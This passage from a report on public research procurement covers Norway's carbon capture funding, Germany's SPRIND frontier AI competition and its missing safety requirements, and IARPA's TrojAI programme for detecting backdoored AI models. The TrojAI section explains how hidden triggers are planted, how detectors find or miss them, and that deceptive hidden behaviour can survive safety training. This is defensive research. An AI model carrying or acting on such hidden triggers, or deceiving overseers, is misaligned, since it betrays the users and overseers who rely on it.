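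The five suppliers had fulfilled their contracts, but none of them got to build a plant. The government also stopped a second competition, in which Gassnova had invited other industrial emitters to have carbon capture assessed at their sites.

### From Mongstad to Brevik

Aker's technology did reach a full-scale plant, but at a cement works and about 12 years after its first tests at Mongstad. Norcem, the Norwegian subsidiary of the German group Heidelberg, makes cement at Brevik in south-eastern Norway and emitted about 950,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year. From 2013 it tested four capture technologies there with money from CLIMIT, a state research programme: Aker's amines, a solid material that absorbs CO₂, a membrane and a process based on calcium. Heidelberg chose Aker's before beginning a feasibility study in late 2015.

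Aker could not rely on its Mongstad results alone because cement exhaust contains about 18% CO₂, compared with 3.5–4% at the Mongstad power plant, and carries different impurities. Aker ran a mobile test unit at Brevik for about 7,400 hours, and DNV GL, an independent certifier, then approved the technology for the site.

Brevik became part of Longship, the project that replaced Mongstad. The state again paid for studies in stages, but the competitors were now industrial sites. It offered to finance concept studies for up to three capture projects, and each company chose its own technology supplier. By 2020 two projects remained, Brevik and a waste-burning plant in Oslo then owned by Fortum Oslo Varme. Northern Lights, a company owned by Equinor, Shell and TotalEnergies, would ship the CO₂ about 700 kilometres to a terminal near Bergen and pump it through a pipeline into rock under the North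 Sea.

In July 2020 the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which applies European state aid rules to Norway, approved up to 22.2 billion kroner (€2.1 billion) for the three companies. It was the largest single award the authority had ever approved, according to Gassnova's *ESA approves financing of the Norwegian full-scale CCS project* (2020). The state gave the money as aid for investment and operating costs, and did not buy a capture plant itself.

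The Brevik plant opened in June 2025 and should capture about 400,000 tonnes a year, or 42% of the cement works' emissions. Free Malaysia Today's *Norway launches flagship large-scale carbon capture and storage project* (2025) reports that building Longship and running it for ten years will cost 34 billion kroner, of which the state will pay 22 billion. The Oslo plant was still only planned when Longship began operating.

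### What produced Longship

In the Commission's slides on PCP, Bos writes that a "PCP by Norwegian government" resulted in the world's first and largest full-scale facility for capturing, transporting and storing carbon. The slides do not name the procurement, but the Mongstad competition is the one that fits best. The sums involved make the claim hard to accept as it stands:

| Purpose | Kroner | Who paid |
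|---|---|---|
| Testing capture technologies for Mongstad (budget) | 860 million | The state |
| All planning for the Mongstad plant, including those tests (budget) | About 3 billion | The state |
| Technology Centre Mongstad (state spending to 2012) | About 5 billion | The state, with partners adding their own share |
| Building Longship and running it for ten years (estimate) | 34 billion | The state 22 billion, the companies 12 billion |

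The companies would not have built Longship without the aid, which was about 26 times the budget for testing the Mongstad technologies. In its 2020 proposal for Longship, the Norwegian government explained that emitting greenhouse gases cost less than capturing them, so firms had too little reason to invest. The carbon price covered part of the cost, because companies avoid paying it on each tonne they capture, but it was too low to pay for the project. Political commitment mattered as much. The government that took office in late 2013 promised at least one full-scale plant by 2020. Norway missed that date by five years, but the government kept paying for studies after the Mongstad cancellation.

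The Mongstad competition gave Heidelberg a supplier whose technology had already worked on real exhaust gas, which probably saved time. The competition's amine research was less visible but may have been more useful. It produced methods for measuring harmful emissions and judging whether they were safe, which both of Longship's capture projects used. SaskPower, the Canadian company that built the Boundary Dam capture plant, also used the methods and told Gassnova that they had prevented a delay.

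Longship could probably have gone ahead without Aker. CCS Norway reports that the Oslo plant chose Shell's amine technology, which was already running at Boundary Dam, and qualified it with its own pilot. Heidelberg could have done the same at Brevik. The safety methods would have been harder to do without, since Norwegian limits on amine emissions were stricter than Canadian ones and both projects had to show they could meet them. Separately from the suppliers' competition, Norway had spent about 750 million kroner by 2012 studying how to transport and store CO₂, partly in the area near the Troll gas field where Northern Lights now stores it.

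Bos also expects the facility to cut the EU's CO₂ emissions by 14% by 2030, once large industrial sites connect to it. The EU emits roughly 2.5 billion tonnes a year, so 14% would be about 350 million tonnes. Northern Lights plans to expand to 5 million tonnes a year in its second phase, about 0.2% of EU emissions.

### Proof without customers

The Norwegian state bought good evidence at Mongstad that carbon capture worked and could meet health limits. But companies still had no reason to install the equipment, and Aker waited seven years after its tests before the state approved money for a full-scale plant. A buyer of research on a technology like this therefore has to plan for demand separately, through a purchase, a subsidy, a tax or a rule.

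One project is not enough to establish how often this happens. The state had intended to pay for the Mongstad plant, and might have done so if the site had been more secure. Research can also help to create demand indirectly. Regulators are reluctant to require equipment that may not work or may poison people nearby, but once a technology is proven and its safety can be tested, a government can justify rules requiring it. The Mongstad test centre's emissions permit was the first in the world to cover the health risk from nitrosamines and nitramines, according to a review by the centre's owners.

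Some private demand has followed. In 2022 the fertiliser company Yara signed a contract with Northern Lights to store about 800,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year from a Dutch ammonia plant. Industrial Info's *Norway Opens World's Largest Carbon Capture Operation* calls it the first cross-border commercial agreement of its kind. But most capture projects still depend on public money. In November 2025 the European Commission awarded €2.9 billion to 61 clean technology projects, several for carbon capture, transport or storage, according to Clean Air Task Force's *New Innovation Fund awards underscore growing market demand for CO₂ storage* (2025). Even after Longship began operating, Gassnova's *Experience Report* (2026) described carbon capture and storage as "policy-driven" and dependent on predictable funding.

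## Germany's competition to found frontier AI laboratories

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) is paying ten teams a total of up to €125 million over two years through its Next Frontier AI Challenge. It will then help the best three look for about €1 billion each. SPRIND wants these three to become European laboratories for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. It is relying on investors for the later funding because they already have enough reason to invest in AI. Norway, by contrast, paid to develop carbon capture and then paid for most of the first plant, because companies had too little reason to build one.

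### A public buyer that does not buy

SPRIND is a company owned by the German federal government and has been based in Leipzig since 2019. It spends part of its money through staged competitions called Challenges and shorter ones called Funken ("sparks"). It started 16 of these competitions between 2021 and May 2026, and its Challenges had funded more than 130 teams, according to its slides for applicants, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026).

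Legally, all of them are pre-commercial procurements (PCP). SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026) on intellectual property explains that PCP lets the agency pay teams quickly and with little paperwork, but that EU state aid rules oblige it to take some rights in return. The teams own what they create, but SPRIND can ask for a non-exclusive right to use the results. Contracts since March 2026 limit this right to SPRIND's own purposes. SPRIND can also have a team deposit copies of its work so that the agency keeps access if the team goes bankrupt. All teams get the same non-negotiable terms.

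If a team does not bring its results to market within an agreed period, SPRIND may demand ownership of them free of charge or require the team to license them to other firms on fair terms. This call-back right lapses three years after the contract ends. The FAQ lists only commercial failure as a ground for it, not use against the public interest. Public interest and security matter only if a team wants to transfer its results to a new owner, and either can rule out the transfer. The FAQ is a summary, and the binding contract is the Participation Agreement.

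As of April 2026, SPRIND had never bought the results of any of its competitions, though it had used open-source results. It mentions this in its FAQ to reassure teams that it will not compete with them, but it also means that SPRIND is unlikely to become their customer. Unlike a hospital or a space agency, SPRIND has no operations of its own that need the technology, so it writes its calls around what it hopes the market will want. This makes it a strong example for economists who regard PCP as closely supervised research funding rather than as demand.

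### Ten teams, then six, then three

SPRIND announced the initiative at an AI conference in Copenhagen on 3 December 2025. It first held a small Funke ("spark") competition for concepts, which offered up to six teams €200,000 each and up to five of them another €300,000. Applications for the main Challenge opened on 30 April 2026 (Tech.eu, *SPRIND launches €125M Next Frontier AI challenge to back new AI paradigms*, 2026) and closed on 1 June. The jury heard pitches on 24 and 25 June, and the ten chosen teams began work in July.

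| Stage | Length | Teams | Maximum for each | Maximum for all | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 10 | €3 million | €30 million | February 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 | €8 million | €48 million | October 2027 |
| 3 | 9 months | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | July 2028 |

The stages total €124.5 million, and a team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million. SPRIND takes no shares. It spends more of the budget early than Bos suggests for PCP, with 24% going to the first stage rather than 10–15%, and 37% to the last rather than 50–60%. That makes sense in a field where reviewers can learn little from a design on paper. Bhattacharya's study of Navy contests also suggests that buyers lose good ideas by dropping most firms after a feasibility study, and SPRIND plans to keep six of its ten teams.

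In the first stage, a team must produce some evidence for its main idea, such as a technical report, along with models or code that hint at a new way for AI systems to improve as they grow. In the second, it must confirm or disprove that pattern and find "technical secrets" that improve the relevant measures five- to tenfold. In the third, it must have a working prototype, applications in testing, and documents ready for large investors.

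After each stage, the jury can let a team continue, tell it to change direction or stop it. It judges the approach, the work plan, the team and the economic prospects. The jury cannot give every team the same test, as the PRACE buyers did with their supercomputers, because the projects have little in common and the teams chose their own performance measures in their applications. It has to compare how promising the projects are, as Air Force reviewers do with open topics. According to SPRIND's *Meet the jury*, the jurors ask whether each team, given serious capital, could "build a lab that shifts the global frontier".

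SPRIND (2026) names ten jurors, including Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor; Philipp Herzig, chief technology officer of the software company SAP; and Allison Duettmann, head of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies. Some have interests close to the competition. Pim de Witte runs an AI laboratory, General Intuition, and Johannes Otterbach works for SPRIND and helped start the Challenge. The jurors also advise the teams they will later judge. Jurors who know the field this well can recognise a weak idea behind a good pitch, but may find it hard to drop a team whose plans they helped shape.

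Three of the ten teams come from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight: Aionic Labs, UMA, Weight Space Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Paradigma, After Labs, Feyer and Ontic Labs. The other two are keeping their names secret for now. Some teams work on AI for robots, including "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change. Others are building systems that read live industrial measurements, keep learning while in use, or automate scientific research. One team aims to make language models more efficient by training a model on the learned weights of other neural networks instead of on text or images.

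Under the rules the Commission proposed in September 2026, the four British and Swiss teams could enter a similar competition only by exception.

### How the call steers research

The call is unusually explicit about what SPRIND will not fund. It excludes small improvements to the transformer, the 2017 neural network design that almost all leading language models use. It also excludes copies of established models such as Llama or Qwen, more efficient versions of existing techniques, ordinary AI agents, models adapted to a single field, and projects whose main idea is to make a model bigger. Applicants had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on at least one essential measure, such as how much data a system needs, how much energy it uses or how well it learns continuously.

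SPRIND reasons that a European team copying today's methods would lose to American and Chinese rivals on cost and speed. A change of method would give newcomers a chance, because the incumbents' experience and equipment would count for less. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe's first frontier AI* (2026) lists examples of suitable work, including new architectures, systems that combine neural networks with symbolic logic, and models for protein design.

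The tenfold rule is a functional specification, but the list of exclusions is not, because it rules out particular methods. An earlier draft of SPRIND's website was more permissive, telling teams that they could "optimize and scale" the best existing architectures if they had a credible path to the frontier. The final call relies on a prediction that the next large advance will come from other approaches. If that prediction is wrong, the competition will not fund the work that leads to the advance.

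A tenfold gain must also be measured against a baseline, and PRACE's was out of date by the time its pilots arrived. AI is moving faster than supercomputing did, and a system ten times better than the models of summer 2026 may be unremarkable in summer 2028. It is unclear from the slides whether the jury will update the comparison at each review. It should, because otherwise a team could meet its target and still be behind the leading models.

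The teams' variety is a strength that the supercomputer buyers mostly lacked. If each of ten teams had a 5% chance of a real breakthrough and their chances were independent, the chance of at least one breakthrough would be 40%.

It is harder to tell whether SPRIND changed anyone's research. Most teams had probably chosen their direction before the call, since applicants had to list their existing prototypes, code and models, and several teams are university spin-outs. The money may let them pursue that direction for longer, or keep them in Europe, which is SPRIND's main aim. The jury's scores for rejected applicants could help answer the question in a few years, but ten winners are far too few for the kind of comparison that Howell and colleagues made with thousands of Air Force applicants.

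### What SPRIND requires on safety

The slides for applicants list the milestones for all three stages, the excluded projects and the jury's four criteria. None of these concerns safety. At the end of the first stage, a team must show that it controls its spending on computing, but not that it has examined what its system might do.

SPRIND's application form, *Participate in the Challenge*, allowed a team to make safety its whole proposal but did not require any applicant to discuss it. The form mentions safety once, listing "safety/alignment" among several examples of a "new frontier" that a team might choose. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. "Controllability" also appears once, as one kind of new function a system might offer. A field headed "open research risks" covers parts of the system that are still immature, not dangers to other people. The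 compulsory attachments are CVs, a cost breakdown and a declaration on sanctions against Russia.

According to the slides, the final conditions are in the call for submissions and the contracts, which could contain a duty that the slides omit. If they do, SPRIND gave it no weight in the application form or in the jury criteria it gave applicants.

SPRIND does include safety requirements in other competitions. The robotics version of its *Participate in the Challenge* requires applicants to upload a safety concept of up to one page, covering operating limits, emergency stops, risk reduction and how they will check that these measures work. A jury can reject a team for a bad one. The contract for a 2025 competition on stopping small drones made limiting harm part of the objective, requiring systems to disable drones without collateral damage, explosives or projectiles (SPRIND, 2025). Robots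 and anti-drone systems can obviously injure bystanders, which may be why these calls include safety and the AI call does not. Harm from a language model or an automated research system is less visible, and developers have less established safety practice to follow.

Several jurors care about the subject. In SPRIND's *There's a window of two or three years*, Duettmann hopes for "alignment properties that can be verified rather than inferred" and argues that laboratories should submit to evaluations they did not design and to testing by outsiders. In SPRIND's *We are on the brink of an era in which AI systems*, Andreas Köpf, a software engineer on the jury, would welcome models that are provably correct and that people can interpret. His other examples of a breakthrough include a system that builds a better version of itself in a controlled and observable way. These are personal opinions from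 interviews, which could influence a close vote but which the rules do not require teams to follow.

### New architectures and old safety methods

SPRIND's exclusions make safety more important than it would be in a competition to improve existing models, because many current safety methods depend on how those models work. Developers test a model before release and assume it will behave much the same afterwards, but a system that keeps learning in use could change after passing the test. One of the ten teams is developing such a system. Researchers also look for warning signs in the reasoning that language models write out, and a system that predicts sensor readings or physical scenes may write nothing. Many developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The Next Web's examples of what SPRIND wanted include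 training methods that would replace this step and the rest of the usual process.

A new design could also be safer. Language models are hard to inspect, and developers didn't choose the transformer for being easy to understand. If a system combined a neural network with explicit logical rules, an auditor might be able to check some of its conclusions. If it were made of many small models, an auditor might be able to follow how it worked by reading the messages between them. Herzig, the SAP juror, wants laboratories that are "auditable" by design.

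The competition's incentives work somewhat against safety. Teams advance by showing a large gain on a measure they picked, so a team choosing between a faster design and one that is easier to inspect has a strong reason to choose the faster one. Rewarding "technical secrets" also encourages teams to withhold the information that outside safety researchers would need. If one of the new designs succeeds, work on making it safe may start only after investors have begun to fund its growth.

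SPRIND justifies the Challenge mainly on grounds of independence. Its *Next Frontier AI* warns that Europe depends on foreign AI in industry, healthcare, public administration and security. Duettmann argues that a continent that regulates AI it did not build ends up with neither real sovereignty nor confident rules. This argument has some merit, because officials who can talk to local developers will understand the systems better. But three more laboratories trying to shift the global frontier add to the race that makes developers hurry. At €26.5 million a team, the effect is tiny, though it would be larger if each winner raised a billion.

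Independence is also limited in practice. A laboratory must have its effective headquarters in the EU, Britain, Israel or a member country of the European Free Trade Association, which includes Switzerland and Norway. But teams may rent computing from American companies, and SPRIND holds no shares that would let it block a sale of the company.

### How far the money goes

In the months before SPRIND picked its teams, three young European AI companies raised far more than the whole Challenge will spend:

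| Recipient | Money |
|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence, London | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs, Paris | Over $1 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence, London | $650 million |
| All ten SPRIND teams together, over two years | Up to €124.5 million |
| One SPRIND finalist, over two years | Up to €26.5 million |

The three companies' first large funding rounds total roughly twenty times SPRIND's budget. The gap with the leading laboratories is even larger. SPRIND writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek invest "billions" in their models. A laboratory spending €2 billion a year would use up the agency's two-year budget in about 23 days.

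A first-stage team has about €430,000 a month, and a finalist about €1.7 million. According to the draft website, teams must pay for computing out of this money, though SPRIND planned to negotiate bulk prices. This is enough for a small group to test an idea on modest models, but not to train a model on the scale of the current leaders. SPRIND acknowledges this, and Otterbach calls the €125 million "a launchpad, not the endgame".

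The next step depends on the promised billion. The press release of July 2026 describes supporting the three winners in raising €1 billion each, while the agency's article of the same day has "up to" €1 billion. None of this money is in the Challenge's budget. In SPRIND's *This initiative exists to bring Europe back to the table*, Otterbach sets a goal of investor commitments for each winner by autumn 2028, and a disclaimer below the interview rules out any liability if the money does not come. SPRIND itself provides introductions, coaching and help with the paperwork.

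NASA's contracts for 20 flights gave SpaceX and Orbital Sciences something firmer to show investors. AI companies seem to need this less, judging by the three private rounds. But if Europe's investors already put billions into laboratories with no public backing, a SPRIND winner with a good prototype might have found the money without the agency. Otterbach responds that Europe needs thirty such companies and has three. SPRIND probably matters most for teams that are too unusual or too early for a large investor, and it can find them in the first stage, which costs €30 million.

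All three winners will also need their billion at the same time. Funding ten different research ideas protects SPRIND if one of them is wrong, but a fall in AI investment during 2028 would hurt every finalist.

### SPRIND's case against the procurement rules

SPRIND wants European governments to be able to buy what its competitions produce. *Unlocking Innovation through EU Public Procurement* (Vogt, 2025), which the agency's general counsel wrote for the European Commission, describes the current directives as rigid and bureaucratic. Procedures for innovative products often take 18 to 36 months, by which time the technology has advanced. Officials have to justify and document every unusual choice, so each new idea puts their careers at risk.

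Vogt's main complaint is that a buyer must hold a new competition after a successful PCP, which Vogt considers the chief reason European research fails to become European business. Vogt proposes letting the buyer order directly from the original developer on four conditions. The research contract must have reserved the option, the product must still meet the original requirements without substantial changes, the order must come within five years, and it must be worth no more than 300% of the research contract. Vogt would also exempt first purchases in strategic fields such as AI from the directives altogether, as long as some competition remained. A product tested by one public body would be able to carry an "innovation passport", which other public bodies would have to accept or explain why they did not.

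The Challenge supports part of this argument. SPRIND began funding teams less than three months after opening applications, because PCP is already exempt from the directives. The long delays occur in the later purchase, which is the stage Vogt wants to change.

The 300% limit looks low for a technology as expensive as AI. A team that had received the full €26.5 million could get orders for up to €79.5 million, less than a tenth of the €1 billion SPRIND hopes the team will raise. By comparison, NASA gave SpaceX an order in 2008 worth nearly six times its original development agreement. A direct order would also shut out rivals, but the Commission accepted that drawback in the innovation procedure it proposed in September 2026.

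Vogt's draft would help SPRIND's own teams only a little. It covers solutions that "the contracting authority" has developed and tested. In the Challenge, that authority would be SPRIND, which has no use for the products. The option would be worth something to an AI laboratory only if a public body that meant to use the system, such as a ministry or hospital group, joined the competition at the start and helped to write the requirements.

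## The US programme to detect hidden triggers in AI models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for work on a single safety problem, whereas SPRIND's Challenge lets teams ignore safety. Its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, had several research teams compete to detect AI models that someone had secretly tampered with. The fullest account, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), is by people who managed the programme, ran its tests or held its contracts.

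### Models that misbehave on cue

An AI model learns from examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can teach it an extra rule. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* describes a model that learns to recognise traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but a car that relies on it may drive past any stop sign with a yellow square stuck to it. The square is the trigger, and researchers call such tampering a Trojan or a backdoor. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety rules or write code with security holes.

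Buyers can do little to prevent this. They often receive a finished model, or adapt one that a stranger has published online, and nobody can check all the text that went into it. An attacker needs to tamper with very little of that text. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found 250 doctored documents were enough, whatever the size of the language models they tested.

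IARPA asked for software that could examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a hidden trigger. Contractors could use any method. The programme mostly excluded methods for cleaning training data, because buyers seldom control that data.

### Four contractors and four test organisations

IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four main contractors: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Groups from Purdue, Indiana, Boston and other universities worked with them. Four more organisations did the testing: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. These testers worked alongside the contractors throughout, whereas PRACE's testers had two months with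 their supercomputers.

The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with hidden triggers, and divided the work into rounds. In most rounds they split the models into three sets. They published one set, showing which models had triggers, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept another secret for scoring. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a sealed software package. NIST ran it on its own machines, cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams outside the programme could also enter.

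A team could submit its detector about twice a day. By making small changes and watching its score, it could gradually fit the detector to the secret models in the second set without seeing them. The third set, also secret, was there to catch this. When the testers checked detectors from the February 2021 round, many did better on the published models than on the secret ones, but not significantly better on the second set than on the third. The contractors had overfitted to the published models, but not to the second set.

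Each round had a target score, at first measured by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The penalty is 2.3 for a detector that is 90% sure a clean model is tampered with, 4.6 for one that is 99% sure, and 0.7 for one that always answers 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for example by never giving an extreme answer, which improved their scores without finding any more triggers. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

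### Searching for the trigger or reading the weights

Trigger inversion, one of two families of method the contractors settled on, searches for a small change to the input, such as a patch on a picture, that reliably pushes the model to one wrong answer. If the software finds such a change, the model has probably been tampered with. The search can be very slow. In an object detection round, the testers allowed ten minutes per model, but existing tools needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue group developed a method that discarded unpromising candidates early and finished in a few hundred seconds.

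Weight analysis checks a model for tampering without running it. It calculates statistics on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), such as their average and spread, and feeds them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or tampered with. It is usually fast, but it needs a supply of those known models.

The programme began with image classifiers, moved to text in 2021, and later added object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models. Reese and colleagues report these ROC-AUC scores for strong trigger detectors on each type of model. A dash means their summary tables have no entry.

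| Models tested | Date | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds | 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Text models, five rounds | 2021–22 | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, more varied | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
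| Question-answering models | August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Several teams quickly beat the first target on secret models in 2020, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a message from the test team. Scores stayed high as the tasks changed, but this was largely because the contractors rebuilt their detectors for each new kind of model.

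The perfect score on language models came partly from a change of approach. Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A tampered model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, so once the first word of that sentence appears, the rest follows with unusual certainty, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a starting point and looks for such a sequence. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the score, since guessing would rank the round's 12 secret models perfectly only about once in 924 attempts if half were tampered with. But the test was narrow, because it used so few models and the planted triggers and responses were all fixed text.

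### Where the detectors failed

The testers ran detectors from the image rounds on models from other image rounds. The best ones from August 2020 did somewhat worse on the next round's models and poorly on those from the round after that. One team's detectors carried over better with each round. On its leaderboard site, NIST warned that scores applied only to the dataset in question and did not measure a detector's general quality. Detectors still worked fairly well when a model's architecture changed, but they were very sensitive to training settings that an attacker can choose freely, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

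Less reliable triggers were also harder to detect, though they can still be useful to an attacker who is able to try them many times. The April 2024 round accepted only models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later collected 12 models with less reliable triggers and ran the four best detectors on them. All four had scored 1.00 in the round, but at least one now did no better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the same kind of check had lowered scores only slightly.

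Ordinary models also cause false alarms, because they learn shortcuts too. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this for a planted trigger. The problem is easy to miss in TrojAI's scores, because about half of its models were tampered with. A detector that catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would score roughly 0.96. If an agency used it to scan 10,000 public models, ten of which were tampered with, it would flag nine of those ten along with 999 clean models, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

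A further limit is that the largest models in the programme had nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models, because the number of possible inputs is vast and triggers can be based on a topic or the context of a conversation. The perfect score in the table is consistent with this conclusion because the triggers in that test were very simple.

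From 2022 the programme also funded ways to remove triggers, so that expensive models would not have to be discarded. A repair's score was the share of attacks it eliminated multiplied by the share of ordinary ability the model kept, so a repair that stopped 80% of attacks and preserved 90% of the model's accuracy scored 0.72. SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. For language models, the top entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52, against 0.45 for an entry under the name of NIST's own example code. Safety training may not solve the problem either, since Anthropic researchers had shown that hidden behaviour could survive it and that training against attacks sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

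The testers briefly studied a danger closer to what many AI safety researchers fear, that a model might learn on its own to behave well until nobody can stop it from misbehaving. They built simple games that rewarded this strategy, but no agent developed it by itself, although the testers could easily train agents to use it. TrojAI's evidence therefore concerns deliberately planted behaviour, and its detectors may not find deception that arises in ordinary training.

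### Papers, datasets and missing customers

The final report lists 127 publications. Some have little to do with hidden triggers, such as papers on Gaussian processes (a statistical technique) and on recovering source code from compiled programs. Others propose new attacks, including ones designed to defeat trigger inversion. The contractors' freedom to publish probably helped the field, but it also helped attackers.

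TrojAI's manager was claiming that the programme had affected related science before it had finished, according to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*. Research on hidden triggers did grow during those years, but it would probably have continued without IARPA. The best-known early attacks came before the programme, as did Neural Cleanse, which introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers. Other groups were also active while TrojAI was running. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, a separate contest, had five tracks, one of them for making triggers that are harder to find.

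The datasets are stronger evidence that the programme made a difference, because a university group has little reason to train thousands of models for its rivals to use, or to spend years running other people's software on secret data. NIST published many of the models, and researchers outside the programme have used them, but the programme's managers admit that they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did.

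The report's chapter on commercial and governmental impact lists no company or agency that uses the detectors, and mostly describes the harm tampered models could do. One reason may be a lack of known victims. The programme's researchers ran detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Like the makers of carbon capture equipment, the contractors had shown that their technology could work before anyone felt a strong need to pay for it. Unlike demand for carbon capture, however, demand for the detectors could rise suddenly after a single serious attack.

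### What researchers have found since

Security companies have begun to build their own detectors. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 for language models whose weights are public. Tampered models tend to memorise the doctored training examples and repeat them. The scanner extracts this memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, tests whether each one affects the model as a trigger would, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random, and approximate versions of the trigger often work too.

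Unlike weight analysis, this method does not need a collection of known tampered models. But it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, which is also what BAIT looks for. It also needs the model's files, so a public body that uses a company's closed model over the internet cannot run it. BAIT may work better for closed models, since its developers also tested it on three from OpenAI that they had tampered with through the company's customisation service.

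By November 2026 the concern had spread to AI agents that write software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctored datasets and model files can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. The same month, the security company CrowdStrike presented a two-stage method for checking LoRA models, which are existing models adapted by adding a small file (*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, 2026).

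Removing hidden behaviour remains difficult. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), tried to switch it off in 16 models by pushing their internal activity in a chosen direction while they ran. A direction based on general questions worked no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. TrojAI's testers met a similar limit in detection. Simple probes of a language model's internal activity usually detected when a trigger was active, with an average score of 0.94, but the testers needed the trigger to build them.

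### How close it came to pre-commercial procurement

Like a buyer in a pre-commercial procurement (PCP), IARPA paid competing teams for research and prototypes and let them choose their methods. The testing was more rigorous than in any of the European procurements described earlier. TrojAI contractors could not choose or see the models used to score them, whereas PRACE let suppliers set their own improvement targets and Aker ran the test programme for its own carbon capture technology.

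The programme differed from European PCP in how it chose contractors and in not eliminating them between stages. IARPA invited proposals through a broad agency announcement, an American procedure for buying research in which bidders suggest their own approaches and the agency need not rank proposals against a common specification. The second phase extended the programme to new tasks, and teams from all four main contractors on IARPA's list co-wrote the final report. The rounds determined leaderboard positions but did not decide which teams stayed under contract. This kept different methods alive, which helped when weight analysis fell behind on the more varied object detectors, but it gave IARPA less of the saving that PCP gets from dropping weak suppliers early.

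TrojAI also lacked the field trials that end a PCP. In such a trial, an intelligence agency could have scanned models it was about to use, and its staff could have judged how many false alarms they could tolerate. IARPA was better placed than SPRIND to find a user because it funds research for agencies that might need such a tool. But TrojAI's rounds tested models that the testers had built, and the final report describes no follow-on purchase.

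## German and British purchases of AI testing tools

Germany's Cyberagentur, a federal agency that funds cybersecurity research, has its contractors write the tests themselves, whereas TrojAI left testing to separate teams. In its HEGEMON programme, a pre-commercial procurement (PCP), four teams adapt general-purpose AI models to work with maps and develop the benchmarks (sets of tasks, test data and scoring rules) used to evaluate them. On 31 August 2026 the British government opened a broader scheme to buy AI research from small firms. One of its first four topics is the risk from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

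### Maps for German security authorities

German security authorities would like to use AI for routine analysis, but most leading models come from American and Chinese companies that no longer publish how they train them. The Cyberagentur's *HEGEMON researches evaluation and adaptation of generative foundation models for safety-critical applications* (2025) gives the example of a soldier who has a model summarise a long order, where a mistake matters far more than in everyday use. The agency found no comprehensive tests for such work.

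The Cyberagentur's tender, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Generative Foundation Models in the Security Context (HEGEMON)*, lists the model faults that concern the agency. Models invent facts and sources, repeat stereotypes from their training data and need a lot of computing power. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads. Firms and universities from the EU, Switzerland, and NATO's members and partners could bid, including American and Japanese teams.

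The four winners, all German, are the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) with the geodata company GAF; the software company dida; the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits; and the Institute for Applied Computer Science (InfAI). Experts from three likely users helped evaluate the bids: the armed forces (Bundeswehr), the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and ZITiS, which develops technology for the security authorities.

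The teams work on three tasks. dida's *HEGEMON*, a project page, explains what they involve:

- **Country reports.** A model combines dozens of sources into a summary of a security topic in one country, and a reader must be able to trace each statement to its source.
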